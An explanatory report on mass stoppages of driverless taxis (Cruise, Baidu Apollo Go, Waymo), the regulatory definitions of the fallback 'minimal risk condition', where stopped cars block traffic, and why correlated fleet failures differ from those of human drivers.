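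In the second failure, on June 28, nearly 60 cars across the city lost contact with a Cruise server and stopped working over a 90-minute period. Calvin Hu pulled up behind two of them at a traffic light near Golden Gate Park. They didn't move when the light turned green, and more Cruise cars stopped behind him, boxing in Hu and a paratransit bus. Hu escaped by driving over the curbs of the median, and estimated that the blockage lasted at least 15 minutes.

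The largest jam was at Gough and Fulton streets. An eyewitness quoted in the San Francisco Examiner's *Cruise driverless cars blocked traffic for hours Tuesday night* (2022) counted as many as 20 cars, which stood there for about two hours. SFist's *GM Cruise Robotaxis Froze and Blocked SF Streets Far More Frequently* (2022) reports that there were at least eight and that employees had to come and move them. SFist also wrote in its headline that nearly 60 cars stopped "at once", but the internal messages describe a period of 90 minutes, so fewer may have been stopped at any one moment.

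A green light is among the easiest situations for a driverless car, so the trouble near the park probably came from the way Cruise's cars depended on the server and had little to do with how well their models could drive. But if the software had stopped every car that lost its link, and the server had failed all at once, the cars should have stopped within seconds of each other. Cruise didn't publish an explanation, but perhaps the server failed gradually, or each car kept driving until it next needed something from the server.

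In May, the same failure that stopped Cruise's cars also prevented staff from guiding them remotely. This kind of common-cause failure is especially serious because it disables a system and its backup together. Cruise had to send people to the cars instead, which is much slower.

An anonymous Cruise employee wrote to the CPUC in May that the company lost contact with its cars "with regularity". One employee's letter is weak evidence, but two large failures in six weeks partly support it. Smith told Wired that such failures might breach Cruise's permits, since California requires an operator to certify that it has a two-way link to its driverless cars. That requirement may also give companies a legal reason to stop cars that lose the link, even when the cars could drive on safely.

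### The North Beach stoppage of August 2023

On August 10, 2023, the CPUC voted to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The next night, about ten Cruise cars stopped with their hazard lights on in North Beach and blocked traffic for about 15 minutes.

Cruise first blamed the mobile network. The San Francisco Chronicle's *Cruise blames Outside Lands for driverless car traffic fiasco in San Francisco* (2023) quotes the company as citing "wireless connectivity issues". Police said that people at Outside Lands, a large music festival in Golden Gate Park, had overloaded the system. The Truth About Cars' *San Francisco Traffic Stands Still After Cruise AVs Stall in North Beach* reproduces a text message in which a Cruise manager told Aaron Peskin, the district's supervisor, that the festival had affected LTE coverage and remote advisers' ability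 to route the cars. Peskin said that Cruise was considering its own mobile network for the city.

By August 16, Cruise had changed its account and no longer blamed the mobile network for the jam. It told KTVU that a pedestrian had deliberately interfered with one car, which stopped and waited for instructions from a remote adviser. More pedestrians then came into contact with the car, according to Cruise, which prolonged the stop, and other Cruise cars picking up or dropping off riders lined up behind it.

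The second account fits the geography better. The festival was about four miles away, and a city cell usually covers only a few blocks, so a crowd in the park shouldn't directly overload the cells in North Beach. The crowd could still have slowed service there if both areas relied on the same overloaded equipment deeper in the carrier's network. Festival visitors might also have gone on to North Beach and overloaded the cells there, though a bar district can get that crowded on a Friday night without a festival. The police statement adds little, since the police don't run the network and may have been repeating what Cruise told them.

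Cruise also had a reason to prefer the second explanation, that hostile pedestrians caused the jam. It had won permission to expand a day earlier, and the first explanation, that its cars stop when the phone network gets busy, was embarrassing. But the first explanation may have been an honest guess made before anyone had checked the logs.

Both could be partly true. A pedestrian may have stopped the first car, and a slow link may then have delayed the answer that would have released it. Peskin argued that the cause of the stop didn't matter much, because the remote staff couldn't communicate with the cars in time to move them. But he was relying on Cruise's first statement, which Cruise had by then withdrawn for North Beach. The times when the first car sent its request and received an answer would show whether the link was slow, but they aren't public. No carrier has published data on the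 load in North Beach that night, either.

The evidence for a network problem is stronger near the festival itself, where several other Cruise cars stalled the same night. *Autonomous cars are free to roll in San Francisco* (Oreskovic, 2023) cites a report that a police officer drove one of them away but couldn't take control of the others, and that the street eventually had to close. Cruise never withdrew its explanation for these stalls. It told KTVU that field staff had to move several cars because of enormous crowds and because limited bandwidth had delayed its advisers' guidance. The crowds made the cars need help more often and their phones slowed that help, a correlated failure that happened without a power cut. Cruise said it addressed the problems and that they did not recur on the festival's remaining two days.

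### The Wuhan stoppage of March 31, 2026

Police in Wuhan, China, began receiving reports at 8:57 PM on March 31, 2026, that Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The usual figure of at least 100 cars comes from a traffic officer in a video, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Caixin Global put the company's Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000, so the failure may have stopped only part of it, though the officer's count could have been far too low, or most of the cars could have been parked.

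Some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes an account from one of them, Lu Guanggu, who said his car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. He couldn't get through to customer service, and after about 30 minutes an automated voice in the car said the cause was a "network issue". The doors opened, but he stayed inside because of the fast traffic. The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded.

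Police attributed the stoppage to a suspected "system failure", which could mean a fault in the cars, the servers or the connection between them. On April 2, an official at Wuhan's transport bureau said the city was investigating the cause and would publish its findings. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports this promise and adds that Apollo Go had still not disclosed the cause in September.

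Some later articles state the cause more definitely than the evidence allows. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states that the cars lost contact with the company's cloud servers, which triggered a rule that made them stop where they were. 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) also describes a cloud failure. Neither cites an investigator or a company statement for this. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a similar explanation was more likely.

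Passengers' accounts give that judgment some support. The cars stopped on main roads in different parts of the city, and one overloaded mobile cell could hardly have caused that. FintecDaily reports that one passenger reached an agent within seconds of pressing the emergency button, so that car could still make a call over the mobile network. Lu's car later moved off the carriageway, so it could still drive. Both facts are consistent with a failure of the company's servers or of the data connection to them.

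A faulty software or map update would explain much of this too. The passenger who reached an agent had first seen an on-screen message about an abnormality in the "driving system", and only the agent mentioned a network fault. Apollo Go had already had one problem of this kind in August 2024, when it suspended service because of a map fault, according to FintecDaily. The "network issue" in Lu's recorded message is weak evidence, because a company may play the same message for many faults. A server failure is the best single guess, but the official cause remains unknown.

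Apollo Go suspended its service throughout Wuhan the next day, and China stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars for some months. In August, passengers could again order cars in a few outlying districts, though some people found none available. By late November, local officials said Apollo Go was running road tests in one district to prepare for a gradual return of commercial service, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026).

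Apollo Go also updated its risk notice for passengers on August 18. The notice lists network faults, lost communication and power failures among the known risks that riders accept when they order a car, FintecDaily reports. It may help the company in a dispute with a passenger, but other drivers who come up behind a stopped taxi on a ring road haven't accepted those risks.

According to 王 (2026), in *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*, a Chinese national standard whose drafting finished in June allows remote assistance but requires the car's own software to respond safely when the connection is poor or no remote helper is available, for example by making a safe stop. How much this changes will depend on which stops regulators accept as safe, because a car could also respond to a lost connection by stopping in the middle of an elevated road.

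## Stopping as the fallback and what stopped cars block

When a driverless car can't go on, where it stops largely determines who is affected. Stopping in its lane on a slow city street is fairly safe, but everyone behind it has to wait or go around. It would block almost nobody at the curb, but it needs working sensors, a good map and an opening in the traffic to get there.

### In the lane, at the next gap or at the curb

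Developers don't publish their rules for choosing a stopping place, but the main options differ in fairly obvious ways.

| Stopping place | Sensors | Map | Traffic | What the car blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the lane | Enough to brake without hitting anything ahead | Very little, except places to avoid, such as tram tracks | Drivers behind need time to react | The lane, or the whole street if it has one lane each way |
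| At the next gap, such as a driveway or loading bay | A clear view ahead and to the side | Where the openings are | A break in the next lane, if the car has to cross it | An entrance or a loading bay |
| At the curb | A view all round, including behind | Legal spaces, hydrants and bus stops | A free space, and room to maneuver into it | Almost nothing |

A car that has lost its cameras may still be able to brake in a straight line using radar, so stopping in the lane remains possible after more faults than any other option. It is more dangerous when the traffic behind is faster. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 26 meters to stop from 25 mph, but about 104 meters from 65 mph. Stopping in the lane is therefore much riskier on fast elevated roads, where some of Baidu's cars stopped in Wuhan.

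Reaching the curb is harder in a dense city. A car just under five meters long needs a gap of six or seven meters to reverse into. Suppose 1% of curb spaces are free and each block has 15 of them on the car's side. The chance of finding a free space on a given block is about 14%, so the car searches about seven blocks on average. In a blackout, each of those blocks may end at another dark traffic signal.

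Stopping in the next gap at the curb is often a good compromise, since a car across a driveway delays far fewer people than one in a traffic lane. Car developers have long accepted that no single choice suits every case. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) based the stopping behavior on the surroundings and the state of the vehicle.

### What SAE J3016 and the European regulation require

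SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard better known as J3016, is the usual reference for these terms. It sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At level 3 the software drives, but a person must be ready to take over. At level 4 the software must also manage the fallback, meaning the response to a failure or to leaving the operational design domain. A taxi with nobody at the wheel therefore needs level 4 or above.

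In J3016, the minimal risk condition is meant to reduce the risk of a crash. At level 4, its form varies with the failure, the design domain and the conditions at the time. A note allows the car to stop within its current path or to make a longer maneuver out of traffic or back to a depot. A car that stops in a live lane can therefore satisfy the definition, which covers crash risk but not delay to other people.

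SAE International publishes J3016 for voluntary use and states that it imposes no requirements, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) is binding. A manufacturer needs approval under it to sell a fully automated vehicle type in the European Union, and authorities check the driving system against technical specifications in an annex.

The regulation's 2022 text defines the minimal risk condition in nearly the same words as J3016. It also defines the maneuver used to reach that condition, which is aimed at "minimising risks in traffic by stopping the vehicle in a safe condition". "Risks in traffic" is arguably broader than the car's own crash risk, and the regulation's test of unreasonable risk covers both passengers and other road users. But the definitions don't specify where the car should stop either.

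The European text is more specific about what happens after the stop. A remote operator may answer a confirmation request from a stationary car by confirming the maneuver it proposes. After a fallback stop, the operator may also ask the car to move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h, while the software keeps driving. At that speed, the car covers 50 meters in 30 seconds. This is a sensible way to move a car from the lane to the curb, but it needs a connection and a free operator. In the San Francisco outage, such requests would have joined the same queue as the others.

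### Revisions in 2026

The April 2021 edition of J3016 is still current. ISO's equivalent, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is also still in its first edition, though ISO has marked it for revision.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) changed the European rules in March. According to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), the amendment adds provisions for cars that park themselves in garages and removes limits on how many of them a manufacturer can build under one approval. These changes have little to do with how a driverless taxi handles a traffic signal that has lost power.

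A new United Nations regulation on automated driving may matter more. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, the UN's forum for such rules adopted the text in June. On July 30 the United Nations (2026) notified the countries in the underlying agreement, which have six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. The United States is not a party to the agreement, so the regulation won't bind Waymo or Tesla there.

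According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafters replaced "minimal risk" with "mitigated risk", so a car now falls back to a *mitigated risk condition*. The new term is more accurate because a stop in a live lane lowers some risks without minimizing them. The requirements cover when a car must reach this condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up, according to guidance summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. The drafters' examples of an end state range from stopping in the lane to parking in the nearest spot.

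The gap extends to reporting. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a paper submitted to the drafting group in April, notes that manufacturers don't have to report when a car reaches its stopped condition in an unsafe location, and that the regulation doesn't define "unsafe location". An authority that relied on manufacturers' reports could miss nearly all the stops that caused problems in San Francisco.

A separate paragraph on unreasonable disruption to traffic might fill part of the gap. The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) would clarify that a car may still make others adjust their speed, for example by joining from a ramp, slowing for traffic lights or waiting to turn. These examples all come from ordinary driving. Whether ten minutes in a live lane counts as unreasonable disruption will probably depend on the authority that applies the rule. The drafters list remote assistance as later work.

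### Should a stop in a live lane count?

Stopping makes sense as a fallback because a stationary car can't run anyone over, and driving on adds risk when the software can't reliably detect what is around the car. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her too. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman underneath it and dragged her about 20 feet. It would have done far less harm if it had stayed stopped in its lane.

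Bryant Walker Smith, the legal scholar who wrote about the San Francisco outage, accepts that a stop in the lane is sometimes the best a car can do. He objects to a definition under which it always counts as success. In a 2022 post for Stanford CIS (2022), Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, he proposed splitting the minimal risk condition in two:

- The *attainable* condition is the state the car can actually reach, given every constraint on it, including faults in its own driving system.
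- The *expected* condition is the state it should reach, given constraints in the rest of the vehicle and on the road, but ignoring faults in the driving system.

At a minimum, Smith expects the car to stop outside an active lane unless the vehicle or the road prevents it. A stop in the lane meets this standard if a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, because no driver could get the car to the shoulder, or if a blizzard makes the road impassable. If a collision with a deer knocks out the sensors and the software can't determine whether the way to the shoulder is clear, stopping in the lane may still be its best option. But Smith counts that stop as a failure of the driving system, because the rest of the car works and the shoulder is open.

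Without a floor, he argues, the definition of level 4 becomes circular. If the minimal risk condition is whatever state a system can reach, every system that manages to stop has reached it. Level 3 would then disappear, because its standard example is a system that stops in the lane when the person fails to take over. J3016 supports his argument, since one of its diagrams labels a stop in the lane at level 3 a "failure mitigation strategy", while its note on level 4 allows much the same stop as a minimal risk condition.

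After the 2025 outage, Smith applied this to cars waiting for remote assistance. He wrote that a car is level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits, but that level 3 is arguably the better label if it just pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not. By his test, many of the stops on December 20 were failures, because the cars were working and human drivers were getting through the same junctions.

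J3016 contains an example much like these stops, which is a difficulty for Smith. A level 4 car stops for an object in its lane that looks too big to drive over. A remote assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The standard presents this as ordinary remote assistance, not as a failed fallback. Level 3 is also an awkward label for a car that has no driver to take over. The label works better as a criticism, because it describes a car that relies on a person who may not be available.

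Smith's own main objection, also published by Stanford CIS, is that the line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw. He asks, for example, whether a brake actuator is part of the driving system. Full curbs raise a similar problem, because a developer could say that the road prevented its car from parking, while a critic could reply that a human driver would have kept going until they found a space.

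Smith's argument about the definition is stronger, because a standard that every stop meets can't distinguish a good fallback from a bad one. But his floor needs a time limit. Waiting ten seconds at a dark junction is ordinary driving, and even a request for help that holds a car for 30 seconds does little harm. After several minutes, the car has in effect made its fallback stop in the wrong place. The floor also needs an exception after a collision, as the Cruise case shows, when the car should stay where it is until someone has checked around and under it.

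### Eleven entries in *When Stopping Fails*

Evidence about the harm from such stops is mostly anecdotal. The best-known collection is *When Stopping Fails*, a June 2026 survey by Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues. They gathered cases from news reports, city filings and a California legislative hearing, and listed 11 in a table. They don't describe a search method or a rule for including a case. Five of the 11 come from the hearing, which was held in April 2024.

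They sort each case by the part of the driving software that seems to have failed. Of the 11 entries, seven involve control, six planning and five perception, with seven entries given two labels. They label one case in Austin a planning failure because several Waymo cars pulled off the road in bad weather, or tried to, and still partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. They attribute another case in the city, in which a Waymo car blocked an ambulance after a mass shooting in 2026, to perception and planning.

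These labels are educated guesses, since the sources rarely include a car's logs. None of them covers causes outside the car. The survey counts the 2023 North Beach jam as a control failure, although Cruise first blamed the mobile network and then a pedestrian. A car that waits ten minutes for a remote answer doesn't clearly fit any of the labels either, which is a serious gap for studying blackouts.

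The entries are also uneven. Some describe a single event, while others describe a pattern, such as repeated unplanned stops in San Francisco. One is about a food delivery robot that delayed a fire truck. A few aren't really about stopping, including one about a car that drove at night without headlights. Tandon and colleagues attribute the additional harm in the Cruise dragging to a sudden stop, but the car dragged the woman when it moved again.

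Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small and not comprehensive. They hope it is representative, but there is no way to tell. A car that blocks an ambulance is more likely to make the news than one that blocks a side street for four minutes. Calculating a rate would require a count of all such stops and the number of trips or miles driven, and the table has neither. Waymo logged 1,593 stoppage events in San Francisco on one day in December 2025, about 145 times the number of entries in the table. The survey shows what kinds of trouble a stopped car can cause, but not how often this happens or whether it is becoming more common.

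### How one stopped car fills a street

Suppose a driverless taxi halts at the stop line for five minutes on a street with one lane in each direction, and 400 vehicles an hour approach from behind. If none can pass, 33 vehicles collect behind it. At 7 meters each, they form a queue more than 230 meters long, about two city blocks. The queue then runs through the junction behind the taxi and blocks the cross street.

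The line also lasts longer than the stop. If the signal is dark and 500 vehicles an hour can get through the junction from that lane, the line shrinks by only 100 vehicles an hour, because another 400 arrive in that time. After a five-minute stop, the line takes 20 minutes to clear. The stop therefore disrupts the street for 25 minutes, but the company logs only the first five.

If a street has a second lane, most drivers can change lanes and get past a stopped car. Stopped cars close the street completely only if they block both lanes near the same point. When many cars stop across a network, the disruption depends largely on how often this happens.

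### Percolation and the Manhattan study

Percolation theory is the mathematics of how networks connect or break apart as links are added or removed at random. If blocks of a street grid close at random, drivers can at first go around them and still reach every part of the city. Near a certain share of closed blocks, a few more closures cut the grid into separate pieces. On an infinite square grid, this threshold is exactly half.

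Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019), in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, applied this to Manhattan. They studied hackers who disable many ordinary cars at once, but the method works for anything that stops cars where they are. They first simulated traffic on a three-lane road, where each car adjusts its speed to the car ahead and changes lanes when that helps it and its neighbors. After 100 seconds, they stopped some of the cars at random. The runs ranged from light to packed traffic and from no stopped cars to all of them. In about 85% of the runs, traffic stopped completely.

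They then derived a formula for the chance that a road closes. Two stopped cars in neighboring lanes leave no room to pass if they are less than 14 meters apart, measured from center to center along the road. For two cars placed at random on a road of length *L*, with *s* = 14 meters, the chance of this is

(*s* ÷ *L*) × (2 − *s* ÷ *L*)

On a one-kilometer road with two lanes, a pair of stopped cars, one in each lane, has about a 2.8% chance of blocking the road. Six stopped cars in each lane make 6 × 6 = 36 such pairs. If the pairs are independent, the chance that none of them blocks the road is 0.972 to the power of 36, or about 36%, so the road closes with a probability of about 64%. Doubling the number of stopped cars to 12 per lane gives 144 pairs and raises the probability to about 98%. A single-lane road closes as soon as one car stops. With six stopped cars per lane, a three-lane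 road closes only about 15% of the time, because three cars have to line up.

The formula closely matched the simulations, and it also worked when the researchers stopped cars at random in recordings of real traffic. They used it to calculate each Manhattan street's probability of closing, closed streets at random according to those probabilities, and measured the largest group of junctions that drivers could still travel between.

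| Stopped cars per kilometer of lane | Effect in the study |
|---|---|
| About 5 | Disruptive traffic jams begin |
| Up to 10 | Small areas break off, but nearly all emergency services remain within reach |
| About 13 | The network breaks into pieces of similar size |
| 20 or more | Stopped cars block almost every street |

The threshold of 13 is about 10% of the cars that would fit on Manhattan's streets bumper to bumper, or about 30% of the cars there in moderate traffic. With fewer than about 2,500 stopped cars in all, more than 95% of the grid stayed connected. But in one run with 2,500 stopped cars, more than 70% of the roads just south of Central Park closed.

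Vivek and colleagues also estimated the risk when many cars share a system. If all the cars from one of the four largest carmakers, each with about 10% of registered vehicles, were disabled at rush hour, the chance of citywide disruption would exceed 40%. If two of these carmakers' cars were disabled, it would exceed 95%. Splitting the cars among 20 separate communication networks would reduce the risk from a single failure to below 10%. The same reasoning applies to a taxi fleet that depends on one set of servers.

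Some of the study's limits matter more for taxis than for hacked cars. Nobody could compare its results with a real event because none had happened. Its main calculation leaves out the queues that form behind a blockage, so it understates the disruption below the threshold. Separate simulations on a grid did show traffic slowing below the threshold. *Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks* (2020), a follow-up, simulated jams that spread outward from blocked vehicles.

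The most important assumption is that cars stop in random places. Vivek and colleagues ignored junctions because they estimated that the stopped cars would affect only about one in all of Manhattan. That is reasonable for random stops, but a driverless taxi at a dark signal stops at the junction by design. Two taxis side by side at the line can close a two-lane approach, while two cars stopped at random spots along a kilometer of road, one in each lane, would close it only 2.8% of the time. Five taxis lined up in one lane block less than five randomly placed cars would, because the first taxi already closes the lane and the four behind it add little.

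### Today's fleets and the Manhattan threshold

Today's fleets are far too small to cut a whole city into pieces. San Francisco has more than 1,500 kilometers of streets, or at least 3,000 kilometers of lane, counting only two lanes per street. Reaching the threshold of 13 stopped cars per kilometer of lane would take 39,000 cars. If Waymo's roughly 1,200 cars there all stopped at once, spread evenly, there would be 0.4 per kilometer, about 3% of the threshold.

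The conclusion also holds for the December outage, which was more concentrated. If all 829 Waymo cars that entered the affected area had stopped at the same moment, on a third of the city's streets, there would have been about 0.8 stopped cars per kilometer, or 6% of the threshold. The fleet's share of traffic is also well below the 30% in the Manhattan study. If 40,000 vehicles are moving in San Francisco at a busy time, 1,200 taxis are 3% of them.

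Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars across all its cities by the end of 2027. If every one of them stopped in San Francisco, they would reach only about half the threshold, but they would exceed the five cars per kilometer at which the study found disruptive jams. A blackout could also stop several companies' fleets at once, so the total in a city matters more than any one company's share.

Local blockages are therefore a more pressing concern for now than percolation. A fleet can do serious harm long before it disconnects a city's road network, because the harm depends on where the cars stop. In December, one stopped car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, by the city's estimate. A regulator who looked only at the citywide average of 0.8 cars per kilometer would be reassured and miss the few blocks where several cars stood together.

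### Flat batteries on July 4, 2026

Most of the cars that stopped in December could drive on once a remote answer arrived. On the night of July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymo cars in San Francisco stalled in gridlock as crowds left the fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. Several ran out of charge, which no remote answer could fix, and crews had to tow them away, according to Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*. People got out of their cars to shout at the Waymos and found nobody inside. One resident sat in traffic for two hours.

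Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that Waymo employees and the fire department needed several hours to get in and clear the cars. Trock also blames the dead cars for the hours of gridlock. They surely made it worse, but in both accounts the jam already existed when their batteries ran down. Neither account gives the number of cars that ran out of charge.

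The jam alone probably didn't drain the cars' batteries. Waymo's Jaguar has a battery of about 90 kilowatt-hours. If the computers, sensors and air conditioning of a stationary car draw 4 kilowatts, two hours in traffic use 8 kilowatt-hours, or about 9% of a full battery. A car with a half-full battery could stand there for about 11 hours. The cars that ran out of charge had most likely entered the jam with little left, perhaps on their way to a depot. A larger reserve on a night when the city expected huge crowds might have prevented most of these failures.

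A car with a flat battery can't follow any path that a remote helper approves. The European regulation allows a car to move slowly to a better place, but that also depends on the performance it has left. Only manual retrieval works, so more remote helpers would have made no difference to these cars.

Unlike a dark signal or a failed server, the low charge must have been detectable well in advance. J3016 gives the example of a car that loses its main electrical supply and uses a backup source to reach its minimal risk condition. Similarly, a car with a low battery could pull over while it still has enough energy to leave the lane, even if that means ending a trip early. It may need to decide before entering a traffic jam, because it may not be able to reach the curb once inside.

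Under Smith's test, stopping in the lane when the battery dies looks as acceptable as stopping there after a driveshaft breaks, because the fault at that moment lies in the vehicle and not in its driving system. But half an hour earlier, the car could still have parked. A minimum standard for the minimal risk condition would have to apply from the time the system could first foresee the stop. Otherwise, a developer could meet the standard by letting its cars drive until they could no longer park.

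## How fleet failures differ from the failures of human drivers

Human drivers crash far more often per mile than Waymo's cars do, but most of their crashes are unrelated. In a driverless fleet, one blackout or server fault can stop hundreds of cars within an hour. Average crash rates reflect very little of this risk.

### How people fail on an ordinary day

Most crashes start with a driver who is drunk, tired or distracted, or who misjudges a gap or another car's speed. About 30% of American road deaths involve a driver over the legal alcohol limit. A driver who falls asleep in Oakland doesn't make a driver in San Jose more likely to fall asleep.

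Police in the United States record about 6.7 million crashes a year over 3.2 trillion miles, or 2.1 per million miles, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). That is about 18,000 a day. If crashes were independent, the daily total would have a standard deviation of about 135, less than 1% of the average. The real total varies much more because human failures are somewhat correlated even without a blackout: ice, heavy rain or a holiday weekend raises the risk for many drivers at once. But the crashes happen in thousands of different places, and each city's ambulances and tow trucks can usually deal with its share.

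### How drivers behave at failed signals

The most detailed field evidence on whether drivers stop comes from signals that had malfunctioned but were still flashing. Researchers at Georgia Tech filmed 51 intersections with such signals and recorded which vehicles stopped. *Observation and Analysis of Driver Behavior at Intersections in Malfunction Flash Mode* (Truong, 2008) analyzes the recordings and summarizes three earlier studies from the same project. Some of the signals flashed red on every side, which legally means an all-way stop. California drivers should treat a dark signal the same way.

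At two intersections with red signals on every side, 87% of drivers going straight on the main road stopped when there was a vehicle on the side street, and 73.4% stopped when there wasn't. Two intersections are a small sample, but in most of the nine cases in a later study, fewer than 90% of drivers stopped. A few drivers followed the car ahead through without stopping at the line. Truong also found that drivers who did stop often went out of turn.

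Other signals flashed yellow to the main road and red to the side street, so drivers on the main road didn't have to stop. When the side street carried more than 500 vehicles an hour, 40% to 60% of main-road drivers generally stopped anyway. This caution can do harm because it makes drivers on the side street think that everyone has to stop. In an earlier survey, 41% of drivers facing a flashing signal expected the cross traffic to stop, and another 41% didn't know what it would do.

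Many people don't stop fully at ordinary stop signs either, which gives a baseline for these figures. One study that Truong cites found a violation rate of 67.6% across 142 urban sites. A driver who rolls slowly through an empty junction breaks the law but may still be watching for traffic, so the share of drivers who stop is only a rough measure of danger.

Human drivers probably find a dark signal harder to handle than a flashing one, because nothing draws their attention to it. Hillsborough County (2025), in Florida, warns that at night even an alert driver may not see the intersection, and that people often don't know to treat it as a four-way stop.

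Much less data exists on how traffic moves at signals that are completely dark. In *Beacon*, Sarker, Islam and colleagues released four hours of records from two large intersections in Memphis, Tennessee, during a blackout in July 2023. The records, made from video, show when each vehicle arrived and which lanes it used. In the busiest hour, 2,453 vehicles passed through one intersection, or about one every 1.5 seconds. This is good evidence that people can keep a large intersection moving without a signal.

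The records don't show how many drivers stopped or yielded. Sarker and colleagues also report average waits of 2 to 20 seconds in the blackout, compared with 17 to 48 seconds with working signals. But these times are weak evidence that a blackout speeds up traffic, because they come from a simulation with fixed signal timings and drivers who behave far more predictably than real ones.

### Crashes at dark signals

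Wallace, Wojtowicz and colleagues (2009), in *Guidelines for Traffic Signal Energy Back-Up Systems*, made one of the few counts of crashes at dark signals. They read the descriptions in more than 1,000 police reports from New York State, from 2003 to 2007, that listed a faulty traffic control device as a factor, and attributed 310 of the crashes to dark signals. Of these, 77.7% were right-angle collisions, compared with 17.8% of all intersection crashes in the state. More than two-thirds of the 310 caused at least one injury.

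Many of the drivers told police they were confused about who had the right of way, and few said they hadn't realized the signal was out. This could be partly because confusion is easier to admit after a crash than failing to look.

Even human drivers' crashes at dark signals come in clusters. Two events account for about one in six of the 310 crashes recorded over five years. The north-eastern blackout of August 2003, which cut power to more than 40 million people in the United States and 10 million in Ontario, accounts for 27, and a snowstorm that left parts of the Buffalo area without power for up to eight days accounts for 26.

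The count of 27 is almost certainly too low. Nearly all of those reports came from New York City and Long Island, although the blackout covered much of the state, and Wallace and colleagues thought some were missing. Their data came from a single police form, and other agencies may have recorded crashes differently. A similar search in Minnesota had been inconclusive.

No sound public count exists for the blackout that hit Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025. Madrid's traffic lights failed, subway trains stopped and Spain's traffic authority asked people not to drive. Some people stayed off the roads, while others had to drive or walk because the trains weren't running. A simple comparison with an ordinary Monday would mix these changes in traffic with the effect of the dark signals.

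Bad weather also makes it hard to tell which crashes were caused by dark signals. During an ice storm in Austin, 118 signals were completely dark at the peak, the Austin Monitor reported, but ice can cause a crash at any junction. Estimating the risk of a dark signal requires knowing how many vehicles crossed one, as well as how many crashed. New York's figures don't include the number of crossings, so they show what kinds of crashes happen at dark signals but not how much more dangerous those signals are than working ones.

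### The same mistake from many drivers

Human drivers can all make the same mistake at a dark traffic signal. A columnist in the Adirondack Daily Enterprise (*Traffic lights out from storm*, 2024) recalled an outage in Malone, New York, when nearly every driver on the main street went straight through as if the light were green. A reader told the Minnesota Star Tribune (*Traffic lights out*) much the same about St. Paul. These are anecdotes, but the mistake makes sense because drivers on a wide main road are used to having priority, so many will assume they still have it when the lights go out.

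The rule for dead signals also varies from place to place. In Portland, Oregon, drivers must treat a dead signal as an uncontrolled intersection unless the city has put up other signs, according to the City of Portland's *Inoperative Electric Traffic Control Signals*. Software has an advantage here because a developer can load each city's rule into every car, while a visitor from California may apply the wrong one.

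Gridlock is another shared human failure. Each driver follows the car ahead into a junction before there is room on the far side, and together they block the cross street. This is a common mistake, and most of them would probably make it again.

Human drivers vary much more than cars running the same software. *Dilemma Zone Warning System Phase I Report*, based on observations of 732 drivers at nine Maryland intersections, found distinctly different responses to the same yellow light. In a blackout, one driver hesitates while the next edges forward or turns around to find another route. Human drivers also don't need permission to move. One who freezes at the line will usually hear horns within seconds, and those behind may go around.

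Human drivers at dark signals tend to cause harm by going when they shouldn't, which is why so many of New York's crashes were right-angle collisions. Waymo's cars in San Francisco mostly caused harm by not moving. Waiting is much less likely to injure someone at the junction, but it can delay people several blocks away, including those waiting for an ambulance.

### What cars in one fleet share

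Human drivers who reach a traffic light that has lost power differ in eyesight, experience and patience, but cars from one fleet use the same trained models and the same threshold for requesting help. If that threshold is too cautious for a blackout, one car after another will hesitate for the same reason.

Cars in a fleet share one map, one pool of helpers and one set of servers, so a single fault or a long queue for help can hold up cars that are nowhere near each other.

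Cars in one fleet don't behave identically, because they approach a junction from different angles, at different times and with different traffic around them. Most of Waymo's crossings in December 2025 succeeded. The cars' failures are correlated but don't always happen together, and even a weak correlation matters in a large fleet.

### The effect of correlation on a fleet

If each of the *N* cars in a fleet has a probability *p* of being stuck at a given moment, the average number stuck is *Np*, whether or not their failures are related. How far the number strays from that average depends on how correlated the failures are.

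Count a stuck car as 1 and a moving car as 0. The variance for one car is *p*(1 − *p*). If any two cars have a correlation of *r*, their covariance is *rp*(1 − *p*). The variance of the total is the sum of the *N* individual variances plus the covariances, and each car has a covariance with each of the *N* − 1 others. This gives

*Np*(1 − *p*) + *N*(*N* − 1)*rp*(1 − *p*) = *Np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

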